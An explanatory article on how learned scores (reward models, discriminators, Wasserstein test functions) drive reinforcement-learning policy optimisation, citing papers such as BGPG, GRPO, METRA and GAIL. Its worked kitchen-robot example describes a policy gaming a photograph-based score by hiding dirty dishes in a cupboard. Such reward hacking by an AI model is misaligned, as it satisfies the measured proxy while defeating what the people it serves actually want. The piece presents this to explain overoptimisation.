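# Learned behaviour scores in reinforcement learning: how they guide policy optimisation and how they fail

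## What is a behaviour score, and how does it change a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. In a video game, the game's score can serve as the reward. Many other tasks have no score, or have one that changes too rarely for the program to learn from it. Engineers can then train a second model, called a scorer, which takes a record of behaviour and returns a number for how good it was. They use that number to train the first program.

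Scorers go by several names. A reward model typically predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. A discriminator classifies behaviour by its source. A verifier estimates whether an answer is correct, and an LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs. Engineers build them in quite different ways, but they all turn behaviour into a number, and training uses that number the same way for all of them.

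### States, actions and returns

At each step the learner is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state and may pay out a reward. The policy, π(a|s), is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters, θ. A trajectory τ is the full record of one attempt: states, actions and any rewards, in order. Its return R(τ) is the sum of those rewards, often with later ones counting for a little less. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the objective that all policy-gradient methods share, the expected return:

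J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

This is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces. The same terms apply to a language model. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its trajectory is the prompt with the finished response. The reward usually comes once, at the end.

Suppose a household robot has to clear up the kitchen after dinner. Its state is the readings from its cameras and joint sensors, its actions are motor commands, and a trajectory is one evening's work. The reward is 1 if every dish is clean and in its cupboard at the end of the evening, and 0 otherwise.

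An untrained robot will almost never get that 1, because it would have to wash, dry and put away forty objects by luck. An evening in which it washes ten plates gets the same 0 as an evening in which it washes none.

The 1 itself is also a problem, because it rewards "every dish in its cupboard" when the household wants the kitchen left the way a considerate guest would leave it, with the half-full bottle of wine kept and the child's drawing still on the table. Nobody can write that as a formula, but most people could look at two kitchens and say which is better.

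There are three rewards to distinguish. The task reward is what the environment supplies, here the 1 for the dishes. The true reward is the quality that the household wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the number that training maximises. A learned score is a stand-in by construction. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes a reward model as "always a proxy for the underlying task preferences". But the task reward is often a proxy too, since a robot that puts away every dish still gets the 1 if it also throws away the drawing.

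### From a score to an update

Training needs to know which way to move θ so that J goes up. That direction is the gradient, ∇J. The REINFORCE method, which dates from 1992, finds it in a few lines. Write p(τ) for the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ. Then

J = Σ p(τ) R(τ), so ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ).

Nobody can sum over every possible trajectory. But ∇p = p ∇log p, by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and putting that in gives

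∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)].

This is an average over the policy's own trajectories, so running the policy a number of times gives an estimate of it. One step remains. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the chance of the starting state, times the chance of each action, times the chance of each reaction from the environment. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms contain θ. The others drop out:

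∇J = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The policy-gradient method runs the policy, then makes each action it took more probable in proportion to the return of the whole attempt, R(τ). The return only weights the log-probability of what the policy sampled. The derivation never differentiates the return, so the return can come from a game's score counter, a human rater or another neural network. A learned score can therefore replace R(τ) without changing the rest of the formula.

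The same formula limits what a score can do, because the sample contains only trajectories that the policy produces. Even if a scorer would give a perfectly cleared kitchen a score of one million, the robot would learn nothing from that score until it cleared a kitchen perfectly.

In practice, weighting the gradient by raw returns makes its estimate noisy. If every score lies between 7 and 9, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled action, only more strongly for the better ones. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π is zero. The score minus the baseline is the simplest form of the advantage. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

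### Eight attempts at one problem

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, gets its baseline from the policy's other attempts. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses. A scorer or an automatic checker marks each one, and the advantage of response *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

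Every token in the response then gets that same weight. Suppose G is 8, and each response is marked 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If only one response is right, its mark is 0.875 above the group mean of 0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.354 gives an advantage of 2.47.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
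| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8 and is the default in the software library PyTorch. Shen and colleagues divide by 8, which gives 2.65 instead of 2.47 and 1 instead of 0.94.

A rare success therefore gets a large push. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong marks, the total update from a group equals its standard deviation times the difference between the average direction of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. When the standard deviation is computed by dividing by 8, as in their version, it is 0.33 for a lone success and 0.50 for an even split, so for the same difference in directions, the evenly split group changes the policy more.

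Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score, which matters particularly for learned scores. If a reward model gives seven responses 0.50 and one response 0.51, the 0.51 response gets the same 2.47 as a single correct proof among seven failures, even if the gap is noise. The division also gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. The *TRL documentation*, the manual for a Hugging Face training library, warns of this difficulty bias and gives a setting that turns the division off.

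When all eight marks agree, the group does not change the policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, which is 92% when p = 1% and G = 8. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a collection with measured solve rates.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied what happens when p is effectively zero. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named tip, and their small language model never produced a correct path on stars with ten arms of ten nodes. They tried plain reinforcement learning and three refinements meant for hard problems: finer credit for individual steps, bonuses for progress, and an objective that rewards at least one success among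 N tries. The success rate stayed at zero with all four methods. On a star with three arms of three nodes, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all four methods learned the task. The plain algorithm eventually solved the large stars when the training data also included stars with five arms of five nodes. Mixing in stars with only two arms, or with arms only two nodes long, did not help.

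A group of attempts that all fail gives no learning signal when the baseline is the group's own mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead uses fixed values of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A group of failures then pushes the policy away from what it just tried, which on average raises the chance of a later success. But this benefit shrinks with the policy's success probability p, and is practically zero for a policy that succeeds once in a billion attempts.

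### Four uses of a score

The simplest way to use a behaviour score is as the only reward. Companies usually do this when they train a chatbot on human preferences. The reward comes entirely from a reward model because the environment provides no signal of whether an answer is helpful.

A score can also be a bonus on top of the task reward, so that training maximises task reward + λ × score, where λ sets how much weight the score gets. The robot would still get its 1 for a finished kitchen, but ten washed plates would now add to its reward. The progress bonus that Prakash and Buvanesh tested works this way, rewarding a step for raising the chance that a helper policy finishes the job from there. They tried helpers that solved 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, so the bonus was non-zero at least half the time, but the model still learned nothing useful, and its responses often decayed into repeated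 characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too unlike the model in training.

Reversing a score's sign turns it into a penalty. Engineers can use a penalty to drive a policy away from a behaviour, for example by subtracting a score for offensive text. A penalty can also keep a policy close to behaviour they already trust, by increasing as the policy moves away from it.

The remaining use does not change the policy's parameters. In best-of-n, the policy makes n attempts, the scorer rates each one, and the user gets the top-rated attempt. If one attempt in ten is good on average and the scorer is never wrong, best-of-10 returns a good one 65% of the time. In the other 35% of cases, none of the ten attempts is good, and best-of-10 can only choose among those ten.

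Test-time search tries to get around that. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOAD, an add-on for driving planners that normally propose a set of routes and pick the one their scorer rates highest. TOAD samples 64 sequences of accelerations and turning rates around the planner's choice, scores the resulting drives, keeps the best eight, centres the next round of sampling on those, and repeats. It subtracts a penalty from each score, equal to the squared distance from the original choice times a fixed weight, because the scorer is more reliable close to what the planner proposed. On NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark made from real driving logs, TOAD raised a planner named iPad from 34.7 to 49.8 points, while re-ranking iPad's own proposals with the same scorer gave 45.6. For another planner, Hydra-MDP, re-ranking lowered the result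 from 40.9 to 37.3, while TOAD raised it to 49.7.

The gains depended heavily on the scorer. When Xu and colleagues searched with a scorer trained only on a fixed catalogue of trajectories, iPad's result dropped to 23.9, well below where it started.

### The KL-penalised objective

The most common penalty in language-model training charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, π₀, which is the policy as it stood before optimisation. The measure of distance is the KL divergence: the average, over responses *y* from the new policy, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. For a given prompt, training then maximises

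E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where r is the score and β is the price of drift. Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, and it would do so even if the score were perfect. With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

π_opt(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging the objective shows why this policy is optimal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does this for whole trajectories and gets β log Z − β · KL(π, π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π matches π_opt. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether r comes from a reward model or from an automatic check of a sum.

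In the kitchen example, a scorer could judge the robot's work from a photograph taken at the end of the evening. The robot responds to a full sink in one of three ways.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dishes in the sink | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Washes them and leaves them on the rack | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
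| Shuts them, dirty, in the cupboard | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

For β = 1, we multiply each reference probability by exp(score), which gives 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82, and 0.10 × 7.39 = 0.74. These add up to Z = 2.15, and dividing each by Z gives the new probabilities. The average score rises from 0.5 to 1.06, with a KL divergence of 0.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Halving β raises the average score to 1.59 and the divergence to 1.06 nats. A fourth response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its score.

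The cupboard trick gets the highest score because the photograph shows clear worktops. The probability of washing the dishes, which is what the household wants, rises from 0.30 to 0.38 under the stronger KL penalty, then falls to 0.27 under the weaker one. That is lower than before training, even though the average score rises at both steps. This is a small example of overoptimisation, and with only three responses it is too simple to show whether a KL penalty gives real protection against it.

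## How can a score be learned from the difference between two policies?

Engineers can train a scorer without human ratings or marked answers. They run two policies, collect trajectories from both, and train a function to give high scores to behaviour typical of the first policy and low scores to behaviour typical of the second. Adding that score to the first policy's reward drives the two policies apart, and subtracting it draws them together. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020, develops this method in detail.

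Pacchiano and colleagues started from the observation that two policies can take similar actions at every step and still end up doing very different things. A robot that steers one degree further left than another at each step soon ends up in a different room. Conversely, two robots that carry plates in different hands have a large KL divergence between their action choices, but they leave the kitchen in the same state. The researchers wanted to compare what actions lead to, whereas KL divergence compares the probabilities of the actions.

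### From trajectories to a distance

An engineer first chooses a behaviour embedding, Φ, which reduces a trajectory to a short description. The description could be the final state, the list of all actions, the total reward, or the reward still to come at each step (the "reward-to-go"). A policy rarely produces the same trajectory twice, so running it many times gives a distribution over these descriptions, which represents the policy.

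Anything the embedding leaves out has no effect on the score. If Φ records only where the kitchen robot stands at the end of the evening, a robot that washed the dishes gets the same score as one that smashed them, as long as both end up by the sink.

The Wasserstein distance then measures how far apart two such distributions are. It is the lowest cost of reshaping one into the other, as if each were a pile of sand. The engineer chooses the cost C(x, y) of moving a unit of sand from x to y. A transport plan specifies how much goes from each x to each y, and

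W(A, B) = min over plans of E[C(x, y)].

Suppose policy A ends at position 0 or 1 on a line and policy B ends at 2 or 3, each with probability one half. We measure a plan for moving A's distribution onto B's by the average distance moved. One plan sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, for an average of 2. The crossed plan sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 2, for an average of (3 + 1)/2, which is also 2. No plan has a smaller average, as the next step will prove.

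The KL divergence from A to B is infinite here, because A ends in places that B never reaches. It would still be infinite if B ended at 200 or 201, whereas the Wasserstein distance would rise from 2 to 200. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for using such distances. When two distributions barely overlap, KL and related divergences either grow without limit or stop changing, so they give training little guidance. Wasserstein distances are also more practical because they can be estimated from samples alone. Computing a KL divergence between embeddings requires the probability of each embedding, which is usually infeasible to calculate when countless trajectories end at the same point.

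### Reading the score off the distance

The distance is one number for a whole policy, but policy-gradient training needs a number for each trajectory. The dual form of the distance supplies one:

W(A, B) = max over f of E_A[f(x)] − E_B[f(y)], where f(x) − f(y) ≤ C(x, y) for every x and y.

The function f is the score. It should be high where policy A often ends and low where policy B often ends. Without the constraint, scaling up f would be enough to widen the gap between them.

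This maximum equals the smallest average of C(x, y) that any transport plan can achieve, and half of the proof is short. For any plan and any f that obeys the constraint, the difference in average scores is the average of f(x) − f(y) over the pairs in the plan. For each pair, f(x) − f(y) is at most C(x, y), so the difference in average scores can't exceed the plan's average of C(x, y). If the two are equal for some score and some plan, both must be optimal.

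In the example, f(x) = −x does this. Its average is −0.5 under A and −2.5 under B. The difference is 2, which equals the cost of the plan above, so the distance is 2.

Pacchiano and colleagues call f a behavioural test function, and they train the policy to maximise

return + β × W(A, B).

Here β is a weight that can have either sign, unlike the penalty coefficient in the KL-penalised objective. When A's parameters change slightly, the best f changes too, but the change in f has no first-order effect on the distance because f is already at a maximum. Engineers can therefore hold f fixed while they update A, and give each trajectory the reward R(τ) + β f(Φ(τ)). *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (2018) had already used the dual solution as a gradient in this way.

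Suppose A earns a task return of 4.5 for ending at 0 and 5 for ending at 1.

| A ends at | Task return | Score f(x) = −x | Reward with β = +1 | Reward with β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 6 |

Trained on task return alone, A would learn to end at 1. With β = +1, it learns to end at 0, further from B. With β = −1, it is rewarded for being closer to B, so ending at 1 beats ending at 0 by 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

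The score is correct only for the two policies it was learned from. With β = −1 and f frozen at −x, the extra reward is +x, so A would keep gaining reward by moving right, even after passing B. Once A ended at 10 or 11, it would be 8 away from B, four times the starting distance, and the correct score would be f(x) = +x. The scorer therefore has to keep learning while the policy learns.

### Learning the score from samples

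In the example the constraint involves only a few pairs of points. For a robot with dozens of joint readings it involves infinitely many, and checking them all is impossible. Pacchiano and colleagues use a smoothed distance instead, which adds to the cost of each plan a term γ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference plan, normally one that pairs outcomes at random. In the dual form, the strict constraint then becomes a charge:

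E_A[f(x)] − E_B[g(y)] − γ E[exp((f(x) − g(y) − C(x, y))/γ)]

The last average is over random pairs of x and y. With smoothing, the two policies can have slightly different score functions, f and g. Without smoothing, f and g are the same function if staying in place has zero cost.

Every random pair of trajectories now gives a usable gradient. The update raises f(x) and lowers g(y) by a step proportional to 1 − F, where F is the exponential term. With γ = 0.1, if the score gap is 0.2 below the cost, F is 0.14 and the update widens the gap. If the gap is 0.2 above the cost, F is 7.4 and the update narrows it, with a step more than seven times as large. For f(x) = g(x) = −x in the example, the gap equals the cost for all four pairs, so F is 1 and the scores do not change.

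The scorer passes the embedding through *m* cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets, then adds up the results using learned weights. Training changes only the weights. With enough waves, this sum can closely approximate any smooth function, and it takes less memory than a scorer that must store every past sample.

The engineers collect trajectories from both policies, update the scorer's weights several times, hold the scorer fixed while they update the policy, then repeat. Pacchiano and colleagues illustrated this with two policies that each steer a particle on a plane with one goal to the left and one to the right. The embedding was the average sideways displacement. A positive β rewarded the policies for moving apart, so each could reach a different goal, while a negative β encouraged them to share one.

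### Behaviour-Guided Policy Gradient

One of the method's two versions, Behavior-Guided Policy Gradient (BGPG), uses attraction to keep training stable. A policy gradient is only reliable close to the policy that produced the trajectories, so a large step can ruin a good policy. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used algorithm from 2015, limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. BGPG replaces that limit with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the two policies' behaviours, so β is negative and B is the policy from the previous update.

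TRPO comes with a guarantee about how much a single update can go wrong, and Pacchiano and colleagues proved a similar one:

V(new) ≥ L(new) − δε.

V is the true expected return, and L estimates it by assuming that the new policy visits each state as often as the old one did. The embedding counts the visits to each state, δ is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two policies' counts, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Any error in L arises because the new policy visits some states more often and others less often. The total change in expected visits is at most δ, and each visit can shift the return by at most ε, so the error is at most δε. If L predicts a gain of 3 points, δ is 0.5 and ε is 4, the error is at most 2 points and the real gain is at least 1.

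However, this theorem does not cover the experiments. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, the visit-count embedding and no smoothing. The experiments used robots with continuous joint angles, an embedding made of actions, and γ = 0.1.

BGPG outperformed KL-based TRPO on all six simulated control tasks tested, with five random seeds each. But the embedding in these runs was the list of actions, so the distance reduces to the average, over states, of the distance between the old and new action distributions. TRPO also compares action distributions state by state, so the result is evidence for replacing KL with a Wasserstein distance, but it provides little evidence on whether comparing whole behaviours helps, which was the paper's motivating idea. The settings may also have favoured BGPG, since Pacchiano and colleagues list three values for its penalty weight and only one for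 TRPO's KL limit. *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (2023) later worked directly with action distributions and derived explicit policy updates for Wasserstein trust regions.

A second group repeated the comparison in *Efficient Wasserstein Natural Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues, 2020), testing BGPG against PPO, a popular successor to TRPO, on six tasks with five trials each. BGPG again scored higher on all six, by 48% on a double pendulum (6,526 against 4,401) but by only 2% on a hopping robot (1,934 against 1,890). The 2% difference is probably noise, because the best method in the study had a standard deviation of 394 on that task. The replication was also not fully independent, because Parker-Holder supplied the code.

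Moskovitz and colleagues developed that best method themselves. They estimated how much behaviour changes for a small step in each direction of parameter space, and took larger steps where it changes little. A penalty, by contrast, only discourages large changes in behaviour after the gradient has picked a direction. Combining these scaled steps with the BGPG penalty gave the highest return on all six tasks.

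Pacchiano and colleagues also reported how many seconds each method, run on the same processor, took to reach 90% of the best reward.

| Task | Particle method | BGPG | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3,720 | 777 | 4.8 times |
| Hopper: stand | 26,908 | 10,817 | 2.5 times |
| Hopper: hop | 23,542 | 12,820 | 1.8 times |
| Walker: stand | 13,497 | 4,082 | 3.3 times |

The table compares BGPG with an earlier method for computing Wasserstein updates, which represents each action distribution by a set of sample points. It shows that a learned score is a faster way to use a Wasserstein distance. It has no figures for KL-based TRPO, so we can't tell from it whether BGPG takes longer than the algorithm it is meant to replace.

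### Behaviour-Guided Evolution Strategies

The other version, Behavior-Guided Evolution Strategies (BGES), can use repulsion to explore. An evolution strategy does not compute gradients through the policy. It adds random noise to the policy's parameters many times over, runs each altered copy, and moves the parameters towards the copies that did well. BGES gives each copy the weight

(1 − β) × (improvement in return) + β × (distance from recent behaviour).

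The policy can therefore move towards copies that earn more reward or do something new. The earlier method NSR-ES also combines reward with novelty, but it describes each policy by a single point and measures novelty by the Euclidean distance between points.

Pacchiano and colleagues tested BGES on a deceptive task with two agents, a simple point and a four-legged robot whose state has 113 numbers. At each step the agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from a goal, and a wall blocks the direct route. Moving straight towards the goal improves the reward until the agent hits the wall, and then it has to move away from the goal to get round. They compared BGES with NSR-ES, a plain evolution strategy and NoisyNet-TRPO, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights. Over five seeds, BGES was the only method that reached the goal with both agents.

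Moskovitz and colleagues found that increasing repulsion by raising β from its default of 0.5 to 0.75 made BGES do worse on the same two tasks.

The clearest evidence that the choice of distance matters comes from an experiment with a swimming robot. Pacchiano and colleagues cut the number of altered copies per round to 80, which left the plain evolution strategy stuck with a poor policy. Adding a Wasserstein term let it improve. Adding a KL term had no effect, and neither did three other measures that compare probabilities point by point (Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and total variation). One would expect this pattern if the distributions hardly overlapped.

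"Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization" also tests attraction on the swimmer, with B replaced by the trajectories of an expert policy whose total reward is above 360. BGES learned far faster than a plain evolution strategy, but this is a weak comparison because the plain strategy makes no use of the expert. The paper presents the experiment as imitation learning, but the embedding was the reward-to-go, so the scorer compared the swimmer's rewards over time with the expert's and had no information about how the expert moved. Someone who has only a video of an expert, and no reward function, could not run this version.

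### The choice of embedding

All these results depend on a hand-picked embedding. On the point task, Pacchiano and colleagues tried three embeddings. The final state and the reward-to-go both worked, but a list of every state along the way failed over five seeds. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is the list's size. The point's state has six numbers and an attempt lasts 50 steps, so the full list has 300 numbers, most of which have nothing to do with getting round a wall. For the four-legged robot, they used the reward-to-go because they found it necessary for learning to walk.

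The most complete description was the one that failed, so an engineer cannot include everything and rely on the scorer to identify what is relevant. But picking the right summary requires knowing roughly what a good solution looks like, and a person who knows that could often write a helpful reward by hand.

The same problem affects two safety uses that Pacchiano and colleagues propose but did not test: using repulsion to keep a policy away from dangerous behaviour, and using the score to flag anomalies. Neither can work if the embedding leaves out the danger. Repulsion can fail even with a perfect embedding, because the distance is an average. If the dangerous behaviour is at position 0, a policy that always ends at 2 has a distance of 2 from it. A policy that ends at 10 nine times out of ten, and at 0 otherwise, has a distance of 9. Training that maximises distance would prefer the second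 policy, even though it does the dangerous thing in one attempt out of ten.

### Learned embeddings

Pacchiano and colleagues left learned embeddings to future work, and Moskovitz and colleagues listed how to find good embeddings in a principled way as an open problem. The most developed answer comes from unsupervised skill discovery, in which a robot learns a range of behaviours without any task reward.

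*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) trains one policy that takes an extra input *z*, called a skill, and behaves differently for each value of it, so each skill is in effect a separate policy. The score comes from the same dual form, but the two distributions are now states paired with the skills that produced them and the same states paired with skills at random. A high score means that a state is typical of one particular skill.

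The embedding φ(s) is a neural network that trains alongside the policy. For each step from state s to s′, the policy gets the reward

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

When the rewards are summed over an attempt, everything cancels except the start and the end, so the total reward is how far the robot has travelled in direction *z* in the embedding. To keep the network from inflating these distances, a single step in the environment can move φ by at most 1. The distance between two states in the embedding is therefore at most the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. A robot that walks away for 200 steps can get a total reward of up to 200, while one that waves its legs on the spot for 200 steps gets almost nothing, because it could return to its starting pose in a few steps.

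*Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already used time steps as the transport cost to learn a score that rewards progress towards a goal. The advantage of time steps over ordinary distance is clear when the robot's only input is a camera, because the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images has little to do with how far the robot has moved. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments, mostly with eight seeds. METRA was the only one that learned to move a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid around from camera images alone, though they used coloured floors so that the images contained information about the robot's position.

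METRA removes the hand-made embedding, but a person still has to choose the distance. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) observes that this choice determines what the skills look like, and it measures distance by differences in meaning between language descriptions instead of time steps. Zhu and colleagues likewise list a badly chosen cost function among the decisions that can make these methods fail. Park and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of using time steps, which is that distance in the embedding is the same in both directions and so can't exceed the number of steps in the shorter direction. If a plate can break in one step, METRA can place the whole plate and the broken one at most 1 apart, so it would count the break as a tiny change even if mending the plate is impossible.

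Research on learned descriptions has continued. *AutoQD* (2025) generates them automatically from how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (2025) found that Wasserstein distances between learned embeddings can separate policies of different ability, using ten trajectories per policy. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on the same objective as METRA. Hand-made descriptions are also still used. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pushes a population of policies apart using descriptions supplied in advance. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) trains language models to act in a simulated household, and describes each trajectory by the share of its actions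 that fall into each of 15 types, such as opening, heating or picking up.

### Language models

A language model already contains a kind of embedding, because it represents each token as a list of numbers and tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses the distances between tokens as the transport cost. It replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the trained model's next-token probabilities and those of the reference policy. If the reference policy would say "cat", a model that says "kitten" is penalised less than one that says "table", whereas KL can penalise both equally. As in BGPG, the dual solution turns the distance into an adjustment to the reward, but here each token gets its own adjustment.

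In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the Wasserstein-trained version of a two-billion-parameter model beat the KL-trained version 61% of the time on summaries and 62% on dialogue. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it won 53% of the time on summaries. If that test also used 250 comparisons, as the main ones did, 53% is only about one standard error above an even split, so the advantage may shrink as models get larger. The extra computation made each training step 2.5% longer.

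Na and colleagues first tried to learn the dual function with a separate network, which is closer to what Pacchiano and colleagues did, but the resulting penalty was too weak. They switched to an iterative calculation that solves the smoothed problem afresh for each token. Cutting this calculation from ten rounds to five reduced the win rate against KL on summaries from 61% to 33%. With five rounds, the calculation still produced a penalty for every token, but the results were worse than without the Wasserstein distance.

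*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) applies attraction to language models that use tools over many rounds. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a useless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. The paper's method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, passes each situation and action through a pretrained text encoder, so that two wordings of the same question get similar encodings. It then learns a score from the difference between the distribution of everything the current policy does and the distribution of what it does in successful attempts. Actions typical of successful attempts score higher, and the method adds this step-by-step score to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

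Jiang and colleagues report steadier training on long tasks, and find that the score can train a policy even without outcome rewards. The method still depends on outcomes indirectly, because building the comparison set requires knowing which attempts succeeded. The score also measures only association, so if a model happens to open its successful attempts with a pointless search more often than its failed ones, that search gets a high score. When the current policy rarely succeeds, the method can use a fixed collection of successful trajectories, which Jiang and colleagues gather in advance by running the initial policy many times and keeping the attempts that worked.

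## How can a score be learned from demonstrations?

A household that cannot define a well-kept kitchen can still film a good housekeeper at work. The simplest way to use the film is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the housekeeper's action in each state. However, errors compound. A robot that puts a plate down slightly off-centre enters a state that the film never shows, so its next prediction is worse. Ho and Ermon (2016) note in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that, for this reason, cloning tends to work only with large amounts of data.

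Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would make the housekeeper's behaviour optimal, then trains the policy on that reward. The robot can now practise and learn to recover from its own mistakes.

Learning a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards explain the same film. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the housekeeper's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes a less trivial family, taken from a 1999 theorem. If Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a long trajectory the additions cancel, except for a term at the start that no action can change. A reward for clean dishes therefore fits the film exactly as well as the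 same reward plus a bonus for moving towards the sink and a matching penalty for moving away.

Choosing among these rewards requires a further assumption. Maximum-entropy methods assume that the expert acts partly at random, with better actions exponentially more likely. This rules out the zero reward, under which the housekeeper would wander at random, but not the sink bonus. Searching for a reward is also slow, because testing each candidate can take a full run of reinforcement learning.

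Ho and Ermon proved that, with no restriction on the reward, inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. An engineer can therefore skip the search and train a policy to match those frequencies directly.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains a discriminator D(s, a) alongside the policy. The engineer runs the policy, then trains D to output values near 1 for state-action pairs from the demonstrations and near 0 for pairs from the policy. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, which makes no difference.) The engineer then updates the policy once, using D's output as the reward, and repeats the cycle with fresh trajectories.

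The best possible discriminator has a simple form. Suppose a certain pair makes up a share *e* of the expert's steps and a share *p* of the policy's. Training D with the usual classification loss maximises

e log D + p log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative e/D − p/(1 − D) to zero gives

D = e / (e + p).

Suppose the pair "holding a clean plate, put it in the cupboard" makes up 6% of the housekeeper's steps. Researchers use three formulas to turn D into a reward.

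| Policy's share | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.75 | 1.39 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| 6% | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 18% | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.39 | −1.10 |

All three fall as the policy overuses the action. When the policy matches the expert on every pair, D is 0.5 everywhere, so every action earns the same reward. The signal then vanishes because no action has an advantage over another.

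Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. However, Ho and Ermon kept only about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration, and Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories. GAIL also needed up to 25 million steps of practice. Kostrikov and colleagues cut that by a factor of ten on average by training on stored steps from earlier versions of the policy.

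### Recovering a reward that transfers

GAIL leaves no reward behind, because its discriminator ends at 0.5 everywhere. An engineer who buys a second robot with shorter arms can't train it on that. Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular shape:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

The policy's action probability, π(a|s), is already known, so training only has to find f. When D reaches 0.5, exp(f) equals π(a|s), which by then equals the expert's probability of taking the action. So f ends up as the logarithm of the expert's probability and does not become a constant.

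That is still a poor reward for a new setting, since it favours whatever actions suited the old one. If the housekeeper always walked left round the table, f rewards going left even after someone moves the table. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

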